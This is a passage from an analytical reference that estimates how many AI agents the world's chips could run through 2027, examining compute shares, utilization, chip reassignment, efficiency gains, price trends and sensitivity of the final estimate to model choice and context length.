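So s is about 0.14 for customers' agents alone and about 0.24 including the labs' own agents. The first figure is somewhat below the 20% that Li and Bye set aside for paying customers. If practice and research agents took two-thirds of research computing instead of one-third, the second figure would be 0.33. If everyone else used a fifth of their chips for agents instead of a tenth, both figures would rise by five percentage points. A reasonable range for the second figure is 0.15 to 0.4.

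### Revenue and research pull in opposite directions

Many investors expect the share that serves customers to rise. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, reasons that demand for training will stabilize while sales keep growing. In its rough model of Anthropic, half of the computing power serves customers in 2026, considerably more than the share in the filing for the first half of that year. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calculated that Anthropic's expected revenue growth would require about $40 billion of computing, or four gigawatts at $10 billion each, even if its research computing stayed flat.

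By August, Patel expected the labs to use a shrinking share of their chips to serve customers, a view he called "very non-consensus". He reasons that a lab making $30 to $40 million in annual revenue per megawatt might put 40% of its computing power into serving customers. If revenue per megawatt doubles, the lab can pay for the same research with half as many serving chips. It could keep the 40% and pay dividends, but Patel thinks executives and boards would rather build more capable AI, because they expect it to be far more profitable.

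Anthropic's plans fit this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan built on using AI to develop better AI. The company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Patel's interviewer objected that shareholders would want a good reason for moving computing power from customers to research. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a lab with 20 gigawatts that moved a tenth of them would give up $200 billion in annual revenue. Patel answered that the labs are already doing this. Anthropic has added more computing power each month, but its revenue gains have stopped growing, so more of each new megawatt must be going to research.

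Slower revenue growth could also mean that customers were moving to competitors or that prices were falling. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, which is consistent with Patel's view. But Sacra, which analyzes private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If that capacity cost about 50% more than usual, the extra cost alone would explain the whole fall, without any shift toward research.

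The forecasts disagree more about the share than about the number of agents. If a lab grows from 5 to 20 gigawatts while the part that serves customers falls from 40% to 30%, that part still triples, from 2 to 6 gigawatts. Patel's forecast could raise s in the wider count. Under the assumptions above, OpenAI and Anthropic use 24% of their chips for customers' agents and 20% for their own. If research rose to 70% of their computing power and half of it went to practice runs and research agents, those shares would become 18% and 35%, raising the total from 44% to 53%.

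Patel is probably right about the direction at the labs that lead in research, as long as AI research keeps improving their products. The share could shift back toward customers if research stopped paying off or financing became tight. Limits on releasing new models would shift it away from customers, since a lab that can't sell its best model earns less from each serving chip and has less reason to add more.

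### Daily peaks and spare capacity

Capacity reserved for agents sits idle part of the time because providers need enough chips for the busiest hours. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, nighttime requests fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, which gave a u of about 0.59. Providers also need spare capacity for sudden surges and broken machines. If a provider kept 20% more capacity than its usual peak requires, a figure chosen only for illustration, u would fall to 0.49.

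Agents that can wait raise u. An agent that reviews a large program overnight does not need chips at two in the afternoon. Suppose that a fifth of the daytime work on that platform moved to the night. The daytime load would fall from 100 to 80 and the nighttime load would rise from 17.6 to 37.6. The provider would then need only 80 units of capacity, and u would be

((80 + 37.6) / 2) / 80 ≈ 0.74

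Moving 41% of the daytime work would level the load and bring u to 1, before any safety margin. The provider could then do the same work with 41% fewer chips. Or it could keep all its chips, run additional agents at night, and supply 70% more agent-hours. Pausing a session until evening requires only one extra prefill.

Demand varies less over the day for a provider with customers on several continents. Labs can also run experiments on their serving chips at night, so chips that aren't serving customers may still be in use. A calculation can account for those nighttime hours by lowering either s or u, but lowering both would count them twice. Denain and Wu note that research chips stand idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while researchers look for bugs, so agents could fill some of those gaps too.

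Published utilization figures often measure something other than u. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI assumed that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. A chip can fall in that range while serving sessions all day, because it may spend most of its time waiting for memory. The number of agents per chip already accounts for that waiting, so multiplying it by 5% to 30% would make the total far too low. 22V Research's figure of 60% utilization for Anthropic as a whole is an assumption in a rough revenue calculation, not a measurement. For customers' agents, u is plausibly 0.5 to 0.75. It can be closer to 1 for practice runs because a lab can schedule them at any hour.

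### How quickly owners could reassign chips

The present share is a poor guide to how many agents the hardware could run if owners wanted more of them. Most of the chips could switch to running agents, since training and inference use the same kinds of chips, although older ones run large models poorly.

The share can change fastest when one company reassigns its own chips. OpenAI stopped training models for two weeks in 2026, according to Patel, and a pause like that frees a large block of chips at once. Under the assumptions above, if all five labs stopped their research and used the chips for customers' agents, s in the narrow count would rise from 0.14 to 0.43. Stopping chat and their other services as well would bring it to 0.53. The labs would do this only in an emergency or for an enormous profit, but they already have the hardware.

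New chips can change the split with less disruption, because nobody has to give up chips they already use. If the number of chips in service grows 2.6-fold a year, about a fifth of them are less than three months old and more than 60% are less than a year old. Giving every new chip to customers' agents would raise s from 0.14 to about 0.32 in three months and 0.67 in a year. These are upper limits, since the labs want many of the new chips for research.

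Chips can move between companies in as little as two months. SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centers, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's access grew over May and June, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Renting chips this quickly is expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October, for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025.

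Deals like these are unusual because SpaceX built its data centers before finding a customer. Patel explains that most cloud companies need a signed customer before lenders will finance construction, so most chips are claimed before they start running. SemiAnalysis says contracts typically last five years. Few chips would become available as old contracts end, because at 2.6-fold growth a year, the chips in service five years ago make up less than 1% of today's stock. A company that wants more chips soon has to pay an existing customer to give them up, or rent from an owner with spare chips, such as Meta.

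Some uses will be hard to displace at any likely price. Meta's advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, or about $240,000 for each H100-equivalent that its recommendation systems and other core business used at the end of 2025. Renting these out at Google's price would bring in about $39,000 each a year. The last few chips surely add much less revenue than the average, so Meta might rent out some of them, but it would not shut down its recommendation systems to run other companies' agents.

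## Whether efficiency gains raise the ceiling

The number of agents one chip can serve changes from year to year as chip designers build better chips, engineers improve the serving software, and developers train small models that perform as well as older large ones. These improvements all make agents cheaper to run, but only some raise the ceiling for a given model. Companies can also spend the savings on better agents instead of more agents.

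### Better chips, better software and smaller models

A better chip raises *a*, the number of agents per chip, for a fixed model. On Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 delivers 12 times as much output per dollar as an H100. Some of that gain comes from running the model with 4-bit numbers, which the H100's circuits don't support. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. A lower cost per token raises the number of agents a given budget can buy, but it doesn't necessarily raise *a*, because a chip can be cheaper per token and still serve fewer agents than a GB300.

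A calculation in H100-equivalents can easily count the gain from newer chips twice. C already includes their extra arithmetic, so only their other improvements belong in a.

Better serving software also lets companies run more agents with the same model on chips they already own. Within months of the AgentX benchmark's first use, engineers had used it to guide more than 70 changes to serving software. Until August 21, AMD's MI355X roughly matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Then an update to vLLM, a widely used serving program, put the B200 ahead without any change in hardware.

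A smaller model that matches an older one raises the ceiling only if owners switch to it. The ceiling for that level of performance then rises, though the ceiling for the older model itself doesn't change. Replacements arrive quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. It has about 744 billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much smaller GLM-5.3 is than the older models it matches.

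Some savings require a new model, not just new software for running an existing one. Qwen3.5 replaces ordinary attention in some of its layers with a method whose memory use does not grow with the context. An operator can't simply add this method to a model trained without it.

### The Inference Performance Index

Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve, because agents also depend on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes both into account along with arithmetic. The unit is the GB300-equivalent, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) notes, so a chip with a score of 0.5 is worth half a GB300. Combining the scores with sales data gives the world's capacity:

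capacity = sum over all chip types of (chips sold × score per chip)

One specification is not enough to compare chips. A GB200 rack has two-thirds of the arithmetic speed of a GB300 rack, 65% of its memory and the same memory bandwidth. A GB200 is therefore worth about 0.67 of a GB300 for work limited by arithmetic, but the two are equal for work limited by bandwidth.

Links between chips matter because large models don't fit on one chip. When more chips can share one copy of a model, each has more memory left for caches. This is partly why a GB300 served 40 times as many agents as an H200 in AgentPerf.

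Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents, largely because of newer chips.

Li expects this pace to slow, partly because some of the gain comes from shifting from old chips to new ones, which can happen only once per generation. Suppose new chips serve ten times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as old ones, and their share of the world's arithmetic rises from 30% to 60% in a year. After that, companies buy only new chips, and total arithmetic keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The shares and the factor of ten are invented, but they roughly reproduce Li's result for the first year.

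| | Share of new chips | Agents per unit of arithmetic (old chip = 1) | Growth of agent capacity in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 3.7 | |
| After one year | 60% | 6.4 | 4.5-fold |
| After two years | 85% | 8.6 | 3.5-fold |
| After three years | 94% | 9.5 | 2.9-fold |

Growth falls back toward 2.6-fold as the old chips become a negligible part of the total. Nvidia's Rubin generation could raise growth again, but only if it improves memory and communication more than arithmetic.

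### The projection of 3.4-fold growth

Six months before it published the index, Epoch AI projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length. It based this on growth in the world's total arithmetic speed, which was 3.4-fold a year, and total memory bandwidth, which was 4.1-fold. Inference needs both, so in the long run its capacity can grow only as fast as arithmetic speed, the slower of the two.

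In the short run, a workload that bandwidth limits can grow faster. Suppose that moving its data takes twice as long as its arithmetic. Bandwidth gains about 20% a year on arithmetic, so the two times become equal after

ln 2 / ln(4.1 / 3.4) ≈ 3.7 years

and capacity could grow 4.1-fold a year until then. In practice this makes little difference. When Epoch AI modeled requests of 8,000 and 128,000 input tokens, both grew at close to 3.4-fold a year.

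The projection of 3.4 and the measurement of 4.6 differ partly because they cover different chips. The projection covers one model on Blackwell chips, so it includes no gain from replacing older generations. But it also assumes that arithmetic grows faster than the 2.6-fold that Li later measured. In Epoch AI's sales data, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. If arithmetic now grows 2.6-fold a year and bandwidth keeps growing faster by the same margin, bandwidth will grow about 3.1-fold. Threefold a year is a reasonable guess for the next two years, assuming a fixed model and context and excluding software improvements.

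### The falling price of a given level of performance

The number of agents could grow much faster if owners switched to smaller models as soon as these caught up with larger ones. Prices give some idea of how fast that happens. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. A talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a range of 10- to 100-fold over 6 to 18 months.

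Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and calculated how the price per token changed for a constant level of capability. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini went on sale. The price did not fall between January and July 2026.

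Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks the whole market, including customers who pay more than they need to. Zhu's main index measures the price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. A version of the index that measures the price per completed task shows no clear decline, but it covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Roodman's data and can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

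Neither price describes agents especially well. Zhu assumes three input tokens per output token and leaves out caching discounts. In the AgentX runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was about 213 times as long as the median output, and most input came from the cache. Roodman's benchmarks resemble exams and games more than long sessions of office work. Training data may also contain some test questions, which would make new, cheap models look better than they are. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale showed signs of this, and leaving them out slowed the estimated decline considerably under two of three statistical methods.

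Roodman's approach is more relevant to a ceiling, because an owner who wants as many agents as possible would choose the cheapest adequate model. But a 13-fold fall in price does not mean that each chip can serve 13 times as many agents, because the price also reflects cheaper hardware and the provider's profit. Multiplying threefold hardware growth by a 13-fold price decline would suggest that the number of agents could grow 39-fold a year, but this would count better chips twice and treat price cuts as added capacity. Anthropic's discount on cached input helped halve the price of an agent-hour, but customers couldn't tell from their bills whether the company's chips could now serve twice as many agents.

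### Larger models, longer contexts and faster replies

Developers have used much of the new capacity for larger models. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026 by Epoch AI's measure, has 1 trillion weights. Kimi K3, which Quilici and colleagues tested in August, has 2.8 trillion. The increase suggests how quickly a developer can use up a year of hardware growth, though two models are too few to establish a trend. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight B200s holds about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves almost no room for caches, so operators have to spread the model over several servers.

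Contexts have become longer as well. SemiAnalysis's standard test used to have 8,000 input tokens per request. In its agent tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000, one in ten had more than 272,000, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. When contexts are longer, a rack reaches its computing limit with fewer sessions. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 requests when each has 8,000 input tokens, but at 130 when each has 25,000.

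The best available growth rate for an agent's hourly input combines several of these changes. That input rose from 3.6 million tokens in METR's 2024 tests to about 31 million in 2026, or nearly threefold a year, which is about as fast as hardware capacity has grown. But the agents did different work in the two years. Most of the additional tokens also come from the cache, so the load on the chips has grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

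Using more tokens per task reduces the number of agents that chips can run only to the extent that the extra tokens stay in the context and fill up memory. According to Conffab, an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to complete a task. If a new model needs twice as many tokens and writes them at the same speed, the task takes twice as long. If the extra tokens don't take up more memory, the chips can still run as many agents, but those agents finish half as many tasks in the same time.

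The faster each agent must run, the fewer agents the same hardware can support. A rack of 72 Rubin chips ran MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies reports that the rack handled 1,536 requests at once at about 32 tokens a second each, or 5 requests at 161 tokens a second each.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Time to first token (nine in ten are faster) |
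|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 31.9 | 48,929 | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 160.9 | 804 | 0.2 seconds |

Here, a fivefold increase in speed cut the number of requests 300-fold. This exaggerates the trade-off, since an operator who wanted 161 tokens a second for many users would set up the rack differently. There is little data on how fast customers' demands for speed are rising. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode sold at twice the token price, which suggests that at least some customers will pay for speed.

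### The same hardware after two years

Suppose a group of companies can run 10 million agents today, and its capacity to run a fixed model triples every year, reaching nine times today's level after two years. The number of agents running by then depends on how the companies use the extra capacity.

| Choice | Hardware | Model | Context | Speed | Agents after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
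| Smaller model with equal performance | × 9 | × 4 | same | same | 360 million |
| Same model | × 9 | same | same | same | 90 million |
| Larger model, longer context | × 9 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 3 | same | 10 million |
| Larger model, longer context, faster replies | × 9 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 3 | ÷ 6.5 | 1.5 million |

Most of these factors have some basis in measurements. The larger model needs three times as much hardware per agent, in line with the increase in weights from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3. The longer context corresponds to going from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, which lowers the estimate for a Blackwell chip from 50 streams to between 11 and 22 after accounting for cached input. The speed factor is the estimated effect of going from 82 to 208 tokens a second on a B300. The factor of four for smaller models is a guess, based on developers halving the hardware needed for a given level of performance each year,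 which is cautious compared with Roodman's price data. Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, but a large model with long contexts could run out of memory sooner than this implies.

The highest result is about 230 times the lowest. The choice of model alone already makes a large difference. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run roughly 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5.

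So far the leading companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build better agents rather than to run more of them. The list price of an hour with a leading agent rose from about $15 in 2024 to $25 in 2026, even though tokens became much cheaper. Forecasters of the number of frontier agents should therefore not assume that every efficiency gain will go into running more agents. Anyone who wants a safe upper bound on accidents does have to assume this, because nothing prevents owners from running the smallest model that is still useful.

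### Cheaper agents and the rebound effect

When greater efficiency makes a product cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. For agents, the effect brings actual use closer to the ceiling without moving it.

A price cut without any technical change raises demand but not the ceiling. Suppose the world's chips could run 10 million agents, customers are running 2 million, and each halving of the price makes customers want 2.8 times as many. If competition halves the price, customers run 5.6 million agents. After another halving they want to run about 16 million, but the chips can still run only 10 million. Providers then have to ration access, slow down replies or raise the price again. If a more efficient model had made the first cut possible, the ceiling would also have doubled to 20 million, because of the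 model rather than the added demand.

Use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate for all providers together. Its *Data Insights* also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last, since it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year. The agents also became more capable, and people would probably have used them more even at the old prices, so not all of this growth is a rebound from lower prices.

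Over several years, greater use can raise the ceiling indirectly, because providers can buy more chips if customers spend more in total. The formula already includes those chips in C, so a separate allowance for the rebound would count them twice.

### How far the gains can go

For a fixed model, the gain from better serving software has a limit that is fairly easy to estimate. Epoch AI's calibration has chips reaching about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Perfect software would multiply output by at most 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 where arithmetic is the limit and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 where bandwidth is. Avoiding unnecessary work can add more, but poor setups have much more to gain from this than good ones. Good setups already take over 90% of an agent's input from the cache, and most of the rest is text the model has not yet processed.

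The gains from smaller number formats will also run out. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory it needs. Two more halvings would leave a single bit per weight, and models tend to lose accuracy as the number of bits falls.

Physics allows far more improvement in chip efficiency than anyone can use soon. A GB300 performs 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 100 bits, which is a rough guess, today's chips use about 300,000 times the minimum energy.

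Engineering limits can arrive much earlier than physical ones. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that the speed of ordinary processors on a single task grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018. Specialized chips got around this slowdown. Google's first TPU, for example, had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural networks. AI chips have already made most of the jump that comes from specializing, so they can't repeat it, but designs that keep all their memory on the chip might provide another.

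The most uncertain part is how small a model can be and still do a given job. A fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information, so there must be a minimum size, but nobody knows how close current models are to it. Agents can look things up, so their models need to store less.

This uncertainty compounds. If capacity for a fixed model grows between 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold a year, the high estimate is 1.8 times the low one after a year, 3 times after two years, 5.5 times after three and 17 times after five. The choice of model adds a larger uncertainty. An author can still calculate a ceiling for the end of 2027 using a model that exists, even if few people will be using it by then. For 2030, the author would have to guess the size, context length and speed of a model that nobody has designed.

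Extending recent growth that far also runs into the limits of the electricity supply. At 2.6-fold a year, arithmetic capacity would grow 46-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. But even the higher of the two power forecasts would support fewer than 400 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than eight times the 53 million the trend gives for the end of 2026. Estimates for dates after about 2028 are therefore safer if they start from electricity and give the number of agents per gigawatt for several kinds of model than if they extend the growth of the past two years.

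## The full calculation for chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye stop their estimate at the end of 2027, before electricity is likely to replace memory as the tightest limit on the number of chips. They can therefore start from a single quantity, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that factories ship from 2025 through 2027. They convert this memory into GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents each one can serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a result of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents for leading models. This calculation sets s to 1 in the formula N = C × s × a, and the comparison with human working hours also sets u to 1.

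The published summary leaves out the two intermediate numbers, how many chips there are and how many agents each could run. Both can be roughly reconstructed from data on shipments, benchmarks and prices.

### From memory to chips

Epoch AI usually calculates in the other direction, multiplying the number of chips sold by the memory on each one to find how much HBM the chip designers used. Starting from the memory has an advantage, because one total covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and everyone else. A GB300 carries 288 gigabytes, so the simplest conversion is

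GB300-equivalents = memory shipped in terabytes / 0.288

The table below is a reconstruction from chip shipments, not Epoch AI's own count. For 2026 and 2027, it combines DIGITIMES's shipment figures with an assumed average of 190 gigabytes of memory per chip, about what a B200 has.

| Year | Accelerators shipped | Memory, million terabytes | GB300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.4 million Blackwell chips, plus other types | 1.4 | 5 million |
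| 2026 | 15.8 million | 3.0 | 10 million |
| 2027 | 26.0 million | 4.9 | 17 million |
| Total | | 9.3 | 32 million |

The total would be 27 million GB300-equivalents if the assumed average were 150 gigabytes of memory per chip, and 40 million if it were 240. Even the figure for 2025 involves some guessing, because Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 and the H200, which have different amounts of memory. Epoch AI models the changeover between them with an S-shaped curve anchored to six public data points.

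### Agents per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open model, so anyone with the hardware can measure how many agents a chip serves. Li and Bye applied serving benchmarks for this model to their central assumption about hardware and got 1.9 billion agents. At the 57.5 agents per GB300 that NVIDIA reported from AgentPerf, with a speed floor of 30 tokens a second, this would take

1.9 billion / 57.5 ≈ 33 million GB300-equivalents

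which is very close to the 32 million in the table. With a floor of 20 tokens a second, a GB300 serves about 86 agents and 22 million chips would be enough, but that is well below what the shipment figures suggest. The match doesn't prove that Epoch AI used these numbers, because errors in the two estimates could offset each other. Still, 33 million is a reasonable working figure for C.

The choice of benchmark has little effect on the estimate. Quilici and colleagues ran 48 sessions per B300 in AgentX, which replays longer sessions. At that rate, the same chips would run 1.6 billion agents.

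### Agents per chip for models of secret size

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and outsiders can't run these models on a test rack. Epoch AI lists the inputs to its estimate as memory supply, serving benchmarks and agent-hour costs. The costs are probably what connects the closed models to the open ones. If two providers charge the same multiple of their own costs, a model whose agent-hour sells for ten times as much needs ten times as much hardware per agent. Then

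agents on the closed model = agents on the open model × (price of an open agent-hour / price of a closed agent-hour)

At list prices, an hour of the AgentX workload costs $54 on Claude Fable 5 and 86 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so

1.9 billion × 0.86 / 54 ≈ 30 million

Stewart reports 30 to 60 million agents for Fable 5, the lowest estimate for the five models in Epoch AI's chart. The formula reproduces the low end, and it would give the high end if Anthropic's markup were twice DeepSeek's. The top of the wider range, 171 million, would correspond to an agent costing about $9.60 an hour. The formula is inferred from the published results, and Epoch AI may have handled the costs differently.

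Running 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents on 33 million GB300-equivalents would mean one or two agents per chip, compared with 57.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap is hard to explain by model size, because Fable 5 is probably about as large as Kimi K3, which has 1.75 times the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the hardware needed per agent rose in proportion to size, a GB300 would serve about 33 Fable 5 agents and the whole supply could run 1.1 billion. Even if Anthropic ran each agent twice as fast, halving the number per chip, the total would be more than 500 million.

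Anthropic's accounts suggest a lower number of agents. The company earns about $1.60 for each dollar it spends on computing, and less than a third of that spending goes to serving customers, so it earns roughly $5 per dollar of serving cost. At that markup, an agent-hour priced at $54 would cost Anthropic about $11. A GB300 that costs $3.20 an hour could then support 0.3 agents, and 33 million GB300s could support about 10 million agents. This estimate is probably too low, because Anthropic's serving costs include idle and older chips, and many subscribers pay less than the list price.

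On this evidence, the same hardware could run anywhere from about 10 million to 1 billion Fable 5 agents. Epoch AI's figure is a defensible middle value, but a range of 30 to 60 million is much too narrow.

Because the estimate relies on prices, it also changes when a company changes its prices. The same hour of work costs $25 on the newer Fable 5.2. At that price, the formula gives 65 million agents, twice as many as for Fable 5. But the lower price alone doesn't show that Anthropic needs fewer chips per agent.

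### Conversion to working hours

At 4.2 full-time equivalents and 8,760 hours a year for each agent, the three estimates convert as follows.

| | Concurrent agents | Full-time equivalents | Agent-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, low | 33 million | 140 million | 290 billion |
| Leading models, high | 171 million | 720 million | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 17 trillion |

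Li and Bye round the second figure for full-time equivalents to 700 million. Dividing that by 4.2 gives 167 million agents, slightly fewer than the 171 million in Epoch AI's description.

For scale, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. At 40 hours a week with no vacations, they would work 208 billion hours a year. The low figure for leading models is 1.4 times that, and the DeepSeek figure is 80 times.

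These annual totals assume that every chip is already running when the year begins, so they describe 2028 at the earliest. More than half of the memory ships during 2027, so the average stock of delivered chips that year is only about 70% of the year-end stock. This reduces the low figure for 2027 to about 200 billion agent-hours, roughly the same as the knowledge workers' total. Li and Bye's statement that agents could "easily" log more hours than these workers is therefore true of most of their range but not of the low end in 2027.

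### Which assumptions make the figure too high or too low

Assuming that every chip runs agents inflates the figure most. Agents, including those that labs run for practice and research, now get roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they themselves assume that only 20% of that computing power serves paying customers. Agents' share may well rise by the end of 2027. Quilici and colleagues report that agent work already dominates the traffic on production systems, and that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. But a share close to 100% would leave almost no chips for training, chat or advertising.

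Assuming that agents run nonstop doesn't change the number of concurrent agents, but it overstates the hours they run. Customers' agents probably keep their share of the chips busy for 50% to 75% of the year, and practice keeps its share busy for longer.

Li and Bye acknowledge that slow construction could delay the hardware, and the effect would be large because so much of the supply arrives late. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI found, about 40% of the three-year total will ship in the second half of 2027. Measured in memory, which grows more slowly, the share is about 30%. If hardware takes six months to start running after delivery, 60% to 70% of it would be running at the end of 2027.

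Memory also takes time to reach buyers in finished chips. Epoch AI's method for tracking components allows for the time between when a part is used in manufacturing and when the finished chip ships, and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. If chips ship three months after their memory does, about a sixth of the memory shipped through 2027 won't reach buyers until 2028.

A lack of power or money could keep even more chips out of use. Running 33 million GB300s would take about 92 gigawatts, including power for cooling and the rest of the site. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use an average of only 57 gigawatts in 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, sites for all these chips would cost $3.5 trillion. In May 2026, Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, so spending would have to keep rising to pay for the sites.

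Leaving out older chips makes the figure slightly too low. Companies had bought about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. At the H200's rate of 1.4 DeepSeek agents each, those chips would add 10 million agents to the 1.9 billion, or about half a percent.

The calculation also assumes that a terabyte of memory supports as many agents on any chip as on a GB300. An H200 has half the memory of a GB300 but served only a fortieth as many agents in AgentPerf. H200s are a small part of the supply, but DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship only 35% of all accelerators in 2027, and few comparable measurements exist for other companies' chips. If half the memory went into chips that serve half as many agents per terabyte, the total would fall by a quarter. Newer Nvidia chips could offset this. Li found that the average unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for agents in one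 year, and the Rubin generation may also support more agents per terabyte than the GB300.

The calculation assumes that hardware shipped through 2027 will run 2026 models. The figure could be too low if owners switch to smaller models that match Fable 5, or too high if they switch to larger ones with longer contexts. Better serving software would raise the number of agents in both cases.

### Whether the estimate is an upper bound

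Li and Bye's range is a central estimate, not an upper bound, of what the hardware could support if companies installed all of it at once and used it only for agents. As a forecast of leading-model agents at the end of 2027, it is probably about six times too high, because with an agent share of 0.24 and 65% of the chips in operation, only 0.24 × 0.65 ≈ 16% of the capacity would be running agents.

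The range also fails as an upper bound, because the supply of memory and the number of agents per chip are best guesses that could turn out too low. Owners could also choose a smaller model. A safer limit for agents of any kind starts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and takes higher values for the hardware and the number of agents per chip:

40 million GB300-equivalents × 86 agents ≈ 3.4 billion agents

This applies to sessions like those in AgentPerf at 20 tokens a second. Shorter sessions or a smaller model would raise it further.

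### Changing one factor at a time

The following table is this reference's own arithmetic, not Epoch AI's. Each row changes one factor from a starting point of 75 million agents, the geometric mean of 33 million and 171 million. The values for context come from Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6. Cutting the input from 25,000 tokens to 8,000 multiplied the number of streams by 3.4. Raising the input to 128,000 tokens reduced the number of streams to 22% to 44% of the original number, after an adjustment for cached input. The table uses 30% for this case.

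| Factor | Change | Concurrent agents | Agent-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All chips run agents nonstop, with no delay | 75 million | 660 billion |
| Agent share | 0.4 | 30 million | 260 billion |
| | 0.15 | 11 million | 100 billion |
| Utilization | 0.75 | 75 million | 490 billion |
| | 0.5 | 75 million | 330 billion |
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 17 trillion |
| | Claude Fable 5, low estimate | 30 million | 260 billion |
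| Context | A third as long | 260 million | 2.2 trillion |
| | Five times as long | 23 million | 200 billion |
| Chips delayed | Six months | 49 million | 430 billion |
| | One year | 30 million | 260 billion |

The choice of model has by far the largest effect, with results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the low estimate for Fable 5 differing by a factor of more than 60. Context length changes the result by a factor of 11. Results for the six-month and one-year delays differ by less than a factor of two, although delays get more attention in discussions of the data-center boom.

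Three combined cases follow from the same values. The middle case keeps the baseline model and context.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent share | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Utilization | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Model | Claude Fable 5, low estimate | baseline | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Context | five times as long | baseline | a third as long |
| Delay | one year | six months | none |
| Concurrent agents | 0.5 million | 12 million | 6.5 billion |
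| Agent-hours per year | 2.4 billion | 77 billion | 57 trillion |

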